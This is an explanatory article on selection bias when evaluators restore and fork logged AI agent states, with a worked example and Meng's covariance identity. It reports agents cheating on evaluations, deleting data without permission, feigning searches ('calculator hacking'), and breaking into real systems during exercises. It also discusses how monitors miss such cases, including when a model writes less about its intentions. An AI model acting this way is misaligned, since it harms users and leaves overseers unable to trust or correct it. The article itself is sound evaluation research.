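# Selection bias in choosing which logged agent states to fork

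## Logged states, forks and the failure rate to be estimated

In AI agent testing, selection bias is the difference between how often an agent fails from the situations evaluators chose to test and how often it fails in ordinary use. This bias is a serious problem for forking, in which evaluators restore a saved point from an earlier attempt at a task, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how many continuations go wrong. If evaluators restored points at random, the count would reflect how the agent behaves in general. But they often restore points that looked dangerous, so the count reflects only how the agent behaves from those points.

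### Runs, logs and states

An agent is an AI system, now usually a language model, that works towards a goal on its own. Software runs it in a loop, and it calls tools such as a web browser or a code executor and decides for itself how to do the task (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, 2026). A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first input to the last action. During the run, the software logs the model's inputs and outputs (including any written reasoning), what the tools returned, and details such as times and error codes.

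Agent logs can be long. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was producing thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described single runs lasting 10 to 34 hours, one of which included more than 1,800 actions.

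A state is everything that determines how the run can continue from a given step: the text in the model's context, the files, the condition of the tools and of whatever else the agent is working on, and the number of steps the agent has left. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from points in its own failed runs and gave it only the steps that remained. Of their 15,576 continuations, 31% used up those steps, and every one of those failed. Giving the agent a fresh allowance of steps would have started it from a different state.

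Restoring a state takes either a snapshot or a replay. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, takes snapshots. According to AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, a snapshot holds the agent's messages and other working data, the files in chosen folders, and the history of events. It does not include running programs, open network connections, or changes the agent made in the outside world. AISI built the feature so that long evaluations could survive a crash. By default, Inspect deletes the snapshots once an evaluation finishes, so anyone who plans to fork later has to change that setting first.

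Shen and colleagues restored logged states by replay. They started a clean copy of the task's computer, reran the recorded commands in order, and compared the output and changed files with the record after each step. They dropped a run at the first mismatch. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs; the others printed values that differ each time the commands are run. A state has to be restored before it can be forked, so this excluded about a quarter of the runs before anyone considered which states looked dangerous.

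### Flags, forks and the failure chance of a state

With thousands of logs and a limited budget, researchers can restore only some of the logged states. They often choose which ones using a monitor, an automated method for finding patterns in logs. A monitor can be as simple as a search for the word "sorry", or it can be a second language model with instructions on what to look for. The monitor in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is a language model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and labels both whole runs and single actions as cheating or not.

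The other common picker is a red-teamer, a person who attacks a system to find its failures before someone else does. AISI's red-teamers look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time they needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A flag is a mark that a monitor or a person puts on a state to make it a candidate for forking.

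A fork is a new continuation sampled from a restored logged state. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so two forks from one state can diverge at the first action, and one may fail while the other succeeds. The failure chance of a state, written h(s), is the probability that a fresh fork from state s ends in the failure being counted. Shen and colleagues use the probability of success, which is 1 − h(s) when the failure being counted is not solving the task. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for partly written text, as the probability that a response with a given beginning will end up in the rare category of interest.

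The logged ending of a run is one draw with failure probability h(s). An agent may pass through a state with a failure chance of 0.3 and still finish the job, in which case the log records a success. To estimate h(s), an evaluator has to fork the state repeatedly and take the share of forks that fail, which has a standard error of √(h(1 − h)/K) after K forks. With 32 forks, the most that Shen and colleagues' search for the decisive step called for at any one point, the standard error for a state with h = 0.20 is about 0.07. A state with h = 0.001 will show no failures in 32 forks about 97% of the time. Measuring h(s) individually is therefore impractical for most states in ordinary use, and the realistic aim is to estimate an average over many of them.

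### Why evaluators fork

The simple alternative is to run the agent from the start many times and count the failures. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of failures observed, and failures are rare. As a rule of thumb, the relative error is one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so an estimate good to 10% needs about a hundred of them. For an agent that fails in 4 runs out of 1,000, that means about 25,000 runs. Liu and colleagues say that an event with a probability near 1 in 100,000 needs around a million samples, which by the same rule would yield about ten events and an error of about 30%.

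A million short answers may be affordable, but a million agent runs would not be. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) as a coding chat. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over a software-engineering benchmark at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. On the long research and engineering tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the average cost per task in mid-2026 ranged from $3.9 for the cheapest model to $89.9 for the most expensive. At those prices, estimating one failure rate of one agent with the 25,000 runs would cost roughly $100,000 to $2.2 million.

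Forking saves money by skipping the steps already in the log, and this saving grows the later the fork starts. It saves more by starting where failures are common. Suppose a dangerous task has four stages and the agent gets through each with probability 0.1. A full run then succeeds once in 10,000 tries, while a run from the start of any one stage passes that stage once in ten. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations built on this principle, in which testers start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone. The paper states that the results carry over to deployment only if the agent never does better at a milestone, whatever path it took there, than it did from the prepared state, and that the tests do not check this.

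Logged states have an advantage over prepared ones here because the agent actually reached them. AI developers now fork from them for different purposes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast failure rates by drawing conversation openings uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and having an unreleased model write the next reply. Anthropic studied causes by restarting its models from chosen points in the transcripts of real break-ins, with the evidence edited, and checking whether they still went ahead.

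Uniform sampling keeps the forecast unbiased, but finding rare failures again takes many samples. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method, as the company ran it, could measure failure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages, and leaves rarer failures to red-teaming and targeted tests. An evaluator who wants to see failures is therefore tempted to fork the states that look worst.

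### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose each of N runs supplies one state. The selection probability e(s) is the probability that the evaluators choose state s for forking. If they fork every flagged state and no others, e(s) is the probability that s is flagged.

The **overall failure rate** is the average of h(s) over states as they occur in ordinary use, each run counted once:

(1/N) × Σ h(s)

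Let h(s) be the chance that a run fails given that it has reached state s. The average of h(s), weighted by how often runs reach each state, equals the probability that a whole run fails. Forking therefore estimates the same failure rate as full runs, provided the states come in their natural proportions and are restored faithfully. Shen and colleagues tested their restoration at the start of the task, the one point where the success rate was already known. For all five runs they tried, the forks' success rate was statistically consistent with that of the original runs.

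The **flagged-state failure rate** is the average of h(s) over the chosen states only:

Σ e(s)h(s) / Σ e(s)

This is what an evaluator gets by forking the flagged states and dividing failures by forks.

The **share of all runs that are flagged and then fail** has the same sum on top and all N runs underneath:

(1/N) × Σ e(s)h(s)

The fraction of all runs that fail from a flagged state equals the flagged-state failure rate multiplied by the fraction of runs that carry a flag. It cannot exceed the overall failure rate, because it leaves out failures that start from unflagged states.

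In Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models, the incident rate depended heavily on the denominator, although the search counted logged events rather than forks. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search ended with four incidents. That is one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, or one per 120 million scanned. The second figure is the overall rate only if the 472 million unflagged transcripts contained no incidents. That may not hold, since an earlier, narrower search at Anthropic missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain the fourth incident. AISI likewise presents its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

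### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 100,000 recorded runs, with one logged state from each, and the failure being counted is deleting data it had no permission to touch. Nobody has checked how every run ended, which is fairly common with logs this large. The states fall into three groups.

Of the 100,000 logged states, 1,000 are openly suspicious, with h = 0.20. For example, the agent has written that the access rules are in its way and that it will look for a way round them. Another 1,000 are dangerous but don't look it, with h = 0.10. In these, the agent has mistaken a live database for a test copy, and its notes read like a careful engineer's. The remaining 98,000 are ordinary, with h = 0.001.

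A monitor has reviewed all the states and flagged 800 of the openly suspicious ones, 50 of the quietly dangerous ones and 980 of the ordinary ones, 1,830 in total. If the evaluators fork every flagged state, the selection probabilities for the three groups are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.01.

| Kind of state | Runs | h(s) | Expected failures | Flagged | e(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly suspicious | 1,000 | 0.20 | 200 | 800 | 0.80 |
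| Quietly dangerous | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 0.001 | 98 | 980 | 0.01 |
| All | 100,000 | | 398 | 1,830 | |

The overall failure rate is (200 + 100 + 98) / 100,000, or just under 0.4%. One fresh fork from every state would produce about 398 failures, give or take 19 by chance. About half would come from the openly suspicious states. Forks from ordinary states rarely fail, but they would produce almost as many failures as forks from the quietly dangerous states, because there are 98 times as many ordinary states.

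The evaluators can't see the groups or their failure chances, which are known here only because the example stipulates them. They have 100,000 logs, 1,830 flags and money for a limited number of forks.

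## How a flagging rule shifts the estimated failure rate

Suppose the evaluators fork each of the 1,830 flagged states once. About 166 of the forks fail: 160 from openly suspicious states, 5 from quietly dangerous ones and 1 from an ordinary one. Dividing failures by forks gives 9.07%, about 23 times the overall failure rate of 0.398%, even though there were no errors in running the forks.

### The covariance identity

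Write E[·] for the average over all N logged states. The overall failure rate is E[h], and the flagged-state failure rate is E[eh] / E[e]. Subtracting one from the other gives

E[eh] / E[e] − E[h] = (E[eh] − E[e]E[h]) / E[e]

The top of the right-hand fraction is the covariance of e and h, which is positive when states with a high selection probability tend to have a high failure chance. So

flagged-state failure rate − overall failure rate = Cov(e, h) / E[e]

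Meng (2018) derived this identity in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* for any dataset that records only part of a population. The identity is exact when it uses the actual selections, as Meng did, with 1 for each member selected and 0 for each member not selected. If it uses selection probabilities instead, it gives very nearly the average result of applying the same flagging rule many times.

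In the running example, E[eh] is 0.00166, E[e] is 0.0183 and E[h] is 0.00398. The covariance of e and h is 0.00166 − 0.0183 × 0.00398, or about 0.00159, and dividing it by E[e] gives 0.0867. The failure rate among flagged states is therefore 8.67 percentage points higher than the overall rate.

A rule unrelated to h has zero covariance with it and does not bias the estimated failure rate, however few states it picks. For example, evaluators could fork every run whose ID number ends in 7. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a medical version of this in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*. They hid the true outcomes of about half of 10,000 simulated cases at random, and the measured accuracy of their prediction model did not change.

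The covariance can also be negative, and then the flagged states fail less often than the average state. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) gives a survey example in which the estimated infection rate is too low if women are more likely to be infected but less likely to take part.

For a working monitor, though, the covariance is positive, and improving the monitor makes it larger. Suppose a perfect monitor also raises 1,830 flags, on all 1,000 openly suspicious states and 830 of the quietly dangerous ones. Forking those states gives 283 expected failures and an estimated failure rate of 15.5%, 39 times the true rate. The estimate is higher because the evaluators are better at finding the states where the agent fails, even though the agent is no more dangerous than before.

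### Two opposite errors from the same forks

Dividing the 166 failures by all 100,000 runs instead gives a rate of 0.166%, which is about 2.4 times too low. This calculation treats every unflagged state as safe, but in the example the unflagged states would produce another 232 failures: 40 from openly suspicious states that the monitor missed, 95 from quietly dangerous ones and 97 from ordinary ones.

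Both errors depend on the monitor's recall, which here means the share of all expected failures that start from flagged states. The monitor's recall is 166/398, or 41.7%, and it flags 1.83% of states. Failures per fork overstate the overall rate by a factor of recall divided by the share flagged, 41.7/1.83 ≈ 23. Failures per run understate it by a factor of one over recall, 1/0.417 ≈ 2.4. The perfect monitor has a recall of 71%, so the first factor rises to 39 and the second falls to 1.4.

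An evaluator with these forks could therefore report that the agent fails 9% of the time or 0.17% of the time, and defend either number as a plain count. The 9% figure correctly estimates the failure rate from flagged states, and the 0.17% figure correctly estimates the share of all runs that are flagged and then fail, but neither estimates the overall failure rate.

### Why the error lies in the mix of states

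Once the evaluators have restored everything that makes up a state, the only thing left to chance is the new randomness in the fork, and the monitor had no access to that when it raised the flag. So for any given state s,

P(fork fails | s, flagged) = P(fork fails | s) = h(s)

A flagging rule changes how many states of each kind end up in the sample. In the example, openly suspicious states make up 1% of the log and 44% of the flagged set, while ordinary states fall from 98% to 54%. The rule does not change how often each kind fails when forked. The 800 flagged openly suspicious states fail 20% of the time, and so would the 200 unflagged ones. This holds even if the monitor looked at how the logged run ended, because a fresh fork does not reuse that ending.

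Incomplete restoration adds an error of a different kind. Let g(s) be the failure chance of the copy that the evaluators actually manage to restore. The gap between their result and the overall rate then has two parts:

(E[eg] − E[eh]) / E[e] + Cov(e, h) / E[e]

Suppose the openly suspicious states arose while a permissions server was down, and the restored copies have a working server. If the failure chance in those copies is 0.05 instead of 0.20, the forks fail at a rate of 2.5%. This is closer to the true rate of 0.398% than the earlier 9.07%, but only because the error from the working server offsets part of the error from the mix of states. An evaluator who then corrected the mix perfectly would get an estimate below the true rate.

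Williams and colleagues measured the two parts separately for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They isolated the restoration error by having GPT-5.4 continue its own deployment conversations in the test environment and comparing the result with its real record. They isolated the error from the mix by comparing those continuations with GPT-5.4's continuations of conversations from the older GPT-5.2. Restoration caused most of the largest errors. The worst case was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. With perfect restoration, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. But Williams and colleagues sampled their conversations uniformly, so their mix was off only because usage differs between models' deployments. A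 flagging rule shifts the mix much further, by a factor of 23 in the running example.

Agents are harder to restore than chats because their tools depend on files and servers outside the conversation. For internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to tell the real run from the imitation, at first chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The transcript matters partly because it records temporary service failures from the first run, and unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour. If a monitor flags states because of such a failure and the restored copy lacks it, the forks no longer start from the situation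 that was flagged.

### Meng's identity

Meng also wrote the error as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of states selected, σ is the standard deviation of h over all states, and ρ is the correlation between h and being selected. In the running example, f is 0.0183, so the square root is 7.32. With σ = 0.0220 and ρ = 0.54, the product is 0.0867, the same 8.67 points as before.

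This form shows how small the correlation ρ must be for an accurate estimate. With 1,830 states selected, keeping the error within a tenth of the true rate would require ρ to be below about 0.0025. Random selection typically gives a correlation of about 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.0032 for 100,000 states, so a random choice of 1,830 states would also often miss that target. With a correlation of 0.1, even forking half of all the states would leave an error of 0.22 points, more than half the true rate.

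Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Votes are yes-or-no outcomes, so they should be compared with the outcome of a single fork from each state. The correlation between that outcome and being flagged is about 0.19, nearly forty times as large in magnitude. The estimate from the 1,830 flagged forks is off by 8.7 percentage points. Forking one randomly chosen state once gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, but its root-mean-square error is smaller, at 6.3 points.

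The evaluator can't detect this error from the results. The usual 95% confidence interval around 9.07% runs from about 7.8% to 10.4%. With ten forks from each flagged state, it narrows to between 8.7% and 9.5%, but the true rate is still 0.398%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". More forks per state reduce the noise in the flagged-state rate but don't change the mix of states. The evaluator also can't work out ρ from the flagged states and subtract the error, because the sample contains no unselected states for comparison. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, a recent review by Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), likewise notes that estimating the correlation requires either information from outside the sample or assumptions about how the selection worked.

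Meng's identity assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. In a fork study, the judge that decides whether each fork failed, usually another language model, makes mistakes. Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, extended the identity to imperfect medical tests and found that test errors can enlarge, shrink or even reverse the selection error. In the running example, they would mostly make the selection error look smaller. If the judge wrongly marks 1 in 200 harmless forks as failures, a random sample of states gives a failure rate of about 0.90% instead of 0.398%, while the flagged set gives 9.5% instead of 9.07%. The flagged states then seem to fail only 11 times as often as the average state, because the false alarms more than double the average rate.

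### What common flagging criteria do

The size of the distortion, and sometimes its direction, depends on the flagging rule. The table applies several rules to the running example. The counts are invented, and every row describes the same agent, which has an overall failure rate of 0.398%.

| Rule | Openly suspicious | Quietly dangerous | Ordinary | Failures per fork | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
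| Monitor, strict threshold | 600 | 20 | 100 | 17.0% | 0.122% |
| Monitor, original threshold | 800 | 50 | 980 | 9.07% | 0.166% |
| Monitor, loose threshold | 950 | 300 | 9,800 | 2.08% | 0.230% |
| Keywords about evading rules | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 6.73% | 0.101% |
| Keywords about asking permission | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0.10% | 0.002% |
| Novelty | 100 | 100 | 1,600 | 1.76% | 0.032% |
| Disagreement between two monitors | 320 | 95 | 1,940 | 3.20% | 0.075% |

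Many monitors give each state a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes a larger share of ordinary states than of dangerous ones, so failures per fork go up while failures per run go down. Failures per fork are eight times higher at the strict threshold than at the loose one.

The cut-off also affects which kinds of failure get flagged. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes a monitor that scores misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4. To test the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI deleted each known category from its instructions in turn and reran it on examples of that category. The monitor still gave 95% of severity-3 cases a score of at least 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts that score 3 or 4. Forks drawn only from those transcripts would under-represent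 new kinds of failure, and lowering the cut-off to 2 would remove most of that bias.

**Keywords.** A keyword search selects states by what the agent writes. Searching for phrases about getting round a restriction finds agents that say they are doing so, along with ordinary runs that quote such a phrase from a manual. It misses an agent that has mistaken a live database for a test copy, because that agent sees no restriction to get round. Other keywords can make the estimated failure rate too low instead of too high. An agent that writes about asking for permission is probably being careful, so a search for "permission" may collect states that are safer than average. In the table, that search gives a quarter of the true rate.

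**Novelty.** Some evaluators flag states unlike any they have seen before, hoping to find new problems. Ordinary states resemble one another, so this rule over-represents dangerous states and makes the estimated failure rate too high, though less so than a monitor that looks for danger directly. What counts as new also depends on what has come before, so a state is less likely to be selected as its kind becomes more common. For example, a run that mistakes a live database for a test copy is novel the first time but not the five-hundredth. The sample therefore represents the variety of failures much better than their frequency.

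**Disagreement.** Two monitors disagree mostly about borderline cases. Suppose a second monitor has the same selection probabilities as the one in the last row of the table and makes its mistakes independently. The two disagree about 2,355 states, and 3.2% of forks from those states fail, compared with 19.7% of forks from states that both monitors flag. Selecting by disagreement leaves out both the states that both monitors flag and the states that neither flags, so the estimated failure rate can be too high or too low, depending on which omission has the larger effect.

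Selecting borderline cases also makes the monitors look worse than they are. Corbin and colleagues simulated a prediction model that output the exact probability of every outcome and caught 75% of positive cases. It appeared to catch 63% when they made hard cases more likely to enter the test set, and 85% when they favoured easy cases.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often accept that a flagged set exaggerates failure rates and use it only to compare models, on the theory that the exaggeration is the same for both. The covariance identity shows when that works. Let h_A(s) and h_B(s) be the failure chances of models A and B from the same state. Subtracting the identity for A from the identity for B gives

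error in the difference = Cov(e, h_B − h_A) / E[e]

The comparison is fair only if the selection is uncorrelated with the difference between the two models, which is unlikely when the states come from one model's flags. A monitor developed on A's failures picks states where h_A is unusually high, and a different model will often do better there simply because it is different.

Suppose B is a new model that has mostly learned not to evade access rules, but is more likely to confuse live and test databases. B fails from 10% of openly suspicious states, compared with 20% for A, and from 30% of quietly dangerous ones, compared with 10% for A. Across all 100,000 logged states, B's failure rate is 0.498%, a quarter higher than A's. On A's flagged states, B fails 5.2% of the time and A fails 9.07%, so B looks 42% better.

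In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI compared the factual accuracy of GPT-5.5 and its predecessor on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors, and warned that these did not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, and its responses contained an error 3% less often. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, pointed out that such a test should give any new model a small edge, because it consists of cases where the old model is known to do badly. We can't tell how much of the 23% comes from that edge without a similar comparison on unflagged conversations.

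Williams and colleagues checked such comparisons against what happened after release. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On these prompts, the share of replies that helped with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1. In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, and estimates from forks of uniformly sampled conversations had correctly shown a fall. The same reversal happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the 13 cases where a real rate changed by at least half, the challenging prompts gave the right direction 7 times and the uniform sample 12 times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where no model failed on any prompt, and chance may account for some of the others. Still, the ties show that a set of prompts chosen for difficulty can produce no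 failures, which makes it useless for comparing models.

It is better to fork both models from the same states, chosen without regard to either model's failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes roughly this design. OpenAI sampled GPT-5.5 conversations uniformly, simulated both GPT-5.5 and the new model on them, and compared the two simulations with each other rather than with the real record. Restoration errors that affect both models equally then drop out of the comparison. The conversations still come from GPT-5.5's users, and an agent's earlier actions shape its later states much more than a chatbot's replies do. For its coding agents, OpenAI had earlier started both models from a mixture of runs by GPT-5.4 and a near-final GPT-5.5.

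Some evaluators avoid sharing states and let each model produce its own logs, flags and forks. The comparison then depends on the flagging rule staying the same and being equally likely to flag equivalent behavior in each model. If the evaluators loosen the threshold between models, failures per fork can drop from 9.07% to 2.08% with no change in the agent, as the table shows. Even with a fixed threshold, the measured failure rates can fall sharply when the agent's behavior has not improved. Suppose the new model behaves exactly like the old one but writes less about its intentions, so that the monitor flags 200 of its openly suspicious states instead of 800. Failures per fork then fall from 9.07% to 3.7%, and failures per run from 0.166% to 0.046%.

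Epidemiologists faced a changing threshold for testing in 2020. Dempsey describes how Indiana first limited coronavirus tests to people with symptoms or particular risks, then offered them to anyone who wanted one from June 15. Testing healthier people lowers the share of positive tests even if the number of infections stays the same, so Dempsey estimated the chance of being tested separately for each period.

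A real improvement can distort the comparison too. Suppose developers train the agent until it reaches openly suspicious states 100 times per 100,000 runs instead of 1,000, with ordinary states taking their place. The overall failure rate falls by a little less than half, from 0.398% to 0.219%. Failures per fork fall by more than three-quarters, from 9.07% to 1.97%, because the states that training removed were the ones the monitor was good at finding. Corbin and colleagues found the opposite distortion in simulated hospital software that warned doctors against ordering tests with predictable results. When doctors followed the advice, the easy cases dropped out of the record, leaving only the uncertain ones. A standard measure of how well the software ranked patients was then up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a tool that was working.

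## Choosing a state because of how its run ended

Many investigations start from how a run ended, unlike the flagging rules so far, which depended on what a state looked like. A user complains about deleted files, or an automatic check shows that a task is unsolved, and engineers go back to that run's log and fork a state from it.

Suppose someone has now checked how all 100,000 runs in the running example ended and found the expected 398 failures. The evaluators fork the logged state of each failed run and ignore the other runs.

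### Forks from failed runs

A run that has reached state s fails with probability h(s). A rule that picks the failed runs therefore has a selection probability equal to the failure chance itself, e(s) = h(s). Putting this into the formula for the flagged-state failure rate gives

failure rate of forks from failed runs = E[h²] / E[h]

About 200 of the 398 failed runs came from openly suspicious states, 100 from quietly dangerous ones and 98 from ordinary ones. Forking the state behind each failed run once gives 40 + 10 + 0.1 expected failures, or about 50 in 398. This failure rate of 12.6% is about 32 times the overall rate of 0.398%. By the covariance identity, the error is Var(h) / E[h], where h is a state's chance of failure, so the error is zero only if h is the same for every state.

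Choosing a state because its run failed is what statisticians call size-biased sampling. If you ask bus passengers how crowded their bus was, the average answer will be higher than the average load per bus, because fuller buses have more passengers to ask. Dangerous states are overrepresented in the same way, because they lead to more failed runs.

Forking only the successful runs slightly underestimates the failure rate, giving (E[h] − E[h²]) / (1 − E[h]), or 0.349%. If the evaluators forked all 100,000 states once, about 348 of the 398 new failures would come from states whose logged run had succeeded, so a list of the states that failed the first time would miss about seven in eight of the new failures.

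The logged ending can't be counted as an extra fork. The evaluators picked these runs because they failed, so the logged endings alone give a failure rate of 100%. Even with nine fresh forks from each state, including the logged ending raises the estimate from 12.6% to 21.3%.

The same effect can make a useless repair look good. Suppose developers change the agent, restart it from the 398 states where it had failed, and find that 348 of the runs now succeed. The old agent would have done just as well. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports such recoveries in practice, where keeping the beginning of a failed attempt and sampling the agent's tool call again rescued about 15% of the groups of attempts that had originally failed. Before crediting a repair, developers need to fork the old agent from the same states and compare the two agents' results.

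For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and sampled the next action again. Fewer than half of the new actions were destructive. Faulty restoration probably doesn't explain the drop, because the next action depends only on the text in the model's context, so Anthropic had no files or servers to restore. Anthropic concluded that destructive actions are abnormal even in these situations. Size bias strengthens that conclusion, because sessions picked for a destructive action over-represent the points where such actions were likely.

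Picking states because their runs ended badly can be the right choice for training. *MiRL* (2026) describes a way to correct agents that work in a computer terminal by starting practice runs from logged points where they misbehaved. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts every attempt from the beginning, so an agent on a long task may need a great many attempts before it repeats a particular mistake. The method uses a fixed number of starting points for each kind of misbehaviour, so rare kinds get as much practice as common ones. As a result, the failure rate in these practice runs has no direct relation to the failure rate in use.

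### Working back to the overall rate

An evaluator who knows that 398 of 100,000 runs failed can estimate the overall failure rate without forks. But evaluators often have only a set of failures, such as a folder of bug reports, and don't know how many runs produced them. In principle, forks can recover that number.

A state appears among the failed runs in proportion to h, so weighting each failed run by 1/h undoes the selection:

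average of 1/h over failed runs = E[h × 1/h] / E[h] = 1 / E[h]

The overall failure rate is therefore the harmonic mean of h among the failed runs, or one over the average of 1/h. In the example, the 200 openly suspicious states contribute 200/0.20 = 1,000 to the sum, and the 100 quietly dangerous ones contribute 100/0.10 = 1,000. The 98 ordinary ones contribute 98/0.001 = 98,000, because each represents 1,000 runs, 999 of which ended well. The total is 100,000, the original number of runs. Dividing it by the 398 failed runs gives an average of 251, and one over 251 is 0.398%.

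The formula assumes that every state can fail, since a state with h = 0 never appears in the folder. Suppose half of the ordinary states had h = 0 and the other half had h = 0.002. The overall rate would still be 0.398%, but the harmonic mean would be 0.78%. The formula also assumes that all failures are equally likely to reach the folder. If users report every failure from an openly suspicious state but only half of the failures from other states, the harmonic mean is 0.59%.

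The correction breaks down sooner than this because the evaluators have to estimate h for each state. With 32 forks per state, about 95 of the 98 ordinary states show no failures. Their estimated h is zero, so 1/h is infinite and the estimated overall rate is zero, however many failures the other states show.

None of the obvious fixes works. Dropping the states without failures gives about 11.9%, almost as bad as no correction, because it removes nearly all the ordinary states. Adding half a failure and half a success to each state's count avoids the division by zero and gives about 4.6%, but adding a whole failure and a whole success gives 7.5%. These estimates depend mainly on the arbitrary constant added, because the ordinary states make up 98% of the sum and 32 forks provide very little information about them.

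Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They measured whether a language model's written reasoning mentions the factors that sway its answer, using a score that divides by the estimated influence of each factor. The variance of the score grows without limit as that estimate approaches zero, so they kept only factors with an estimated influence above 8 percentage points. This worked for them because very weak influences mattered little to their question. A similar cut-off on h would remove the ordinary states, which account for most of the missing total.

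One version of the correction avoids dividing by an estimate. The evaluators fork each state until a fork fails and record how many forks that took. A state with failure chance h takes 1/h forks on average, so the average over all the failed runs is an unbiased estimate of 1/E[h]. In the example, this average is 251 forks per state.

Forking 398 states 251 times each takes about 100,000 forks, as many as forking every state in the original log once. The result is also less precise, with a typical error of about 13% compared with 5%, because a few ordinary states with very long waits dominate the average. If a restored copy has lost whatever caused the failure, the wait may never end. This method makes sense only when the evaluators have the failed runs but can't access the others.

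### Anthropic's replays of its incident transcripts

A run that ends well can also mislead. The break-ins that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026 happened during hacking exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. Someone reading only that log might conclude that the model stops once it sees that it could do real harm.

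Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it continue for up to 10 actions. The model stood down in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic chose the point because the model had stood down there, which favours points where standing down was relatively likely, so the chance may well be lower at similar points in other runs.

Anthropic offers two interpretations and says it doesn't know which is right. If the model's decisions to stop are fairly independent, it may be likely to stop eventually even if the chance at any given moment is low. For example, if each block of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped in 43% of replays after 100 actions and in 94% after 500. If the decisions are strongly correlated, a replay that doesn't stop early may never stop. In the extreme case, the figure would still be 5.5% after 500 actions. Replays of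 10 actions can't distinguish these cases, which matters a great deal for estimating how much damage to expect. Longer replays would help if the simulated environment stayed reliable for that long.

Earlier in the same run, the model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model decided that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. Only the replays showed that this mistake was common and the later recovery uncommon.

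The 5.5% also depended on what was in the model's context. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other details look fake, the model never stood down. Anthropic then wrote the start of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model always stood down when this opening called the situation real, never when it called the internet simulated, and 14% of the time when it was neutral. These results suggest that evidence of a real victim mattered, but the model stopped reliably only when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real.

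The first of the two main limits Anthropic lists is that a Claude model simulated the tool outputs in replays longer than one action. This is the kind of restoration error described in the previous section, and it could easily matter here because fake-looking details reduced the rate of standing down to zero. If the simulated outputs looked less real than the originals, the true chance of standing down was higher than 5.5%.

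The second limit is that each replay inherits everything the model had already done, so some of the misbehaviour in the replays may just continue what came before. In a related experiment with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it.

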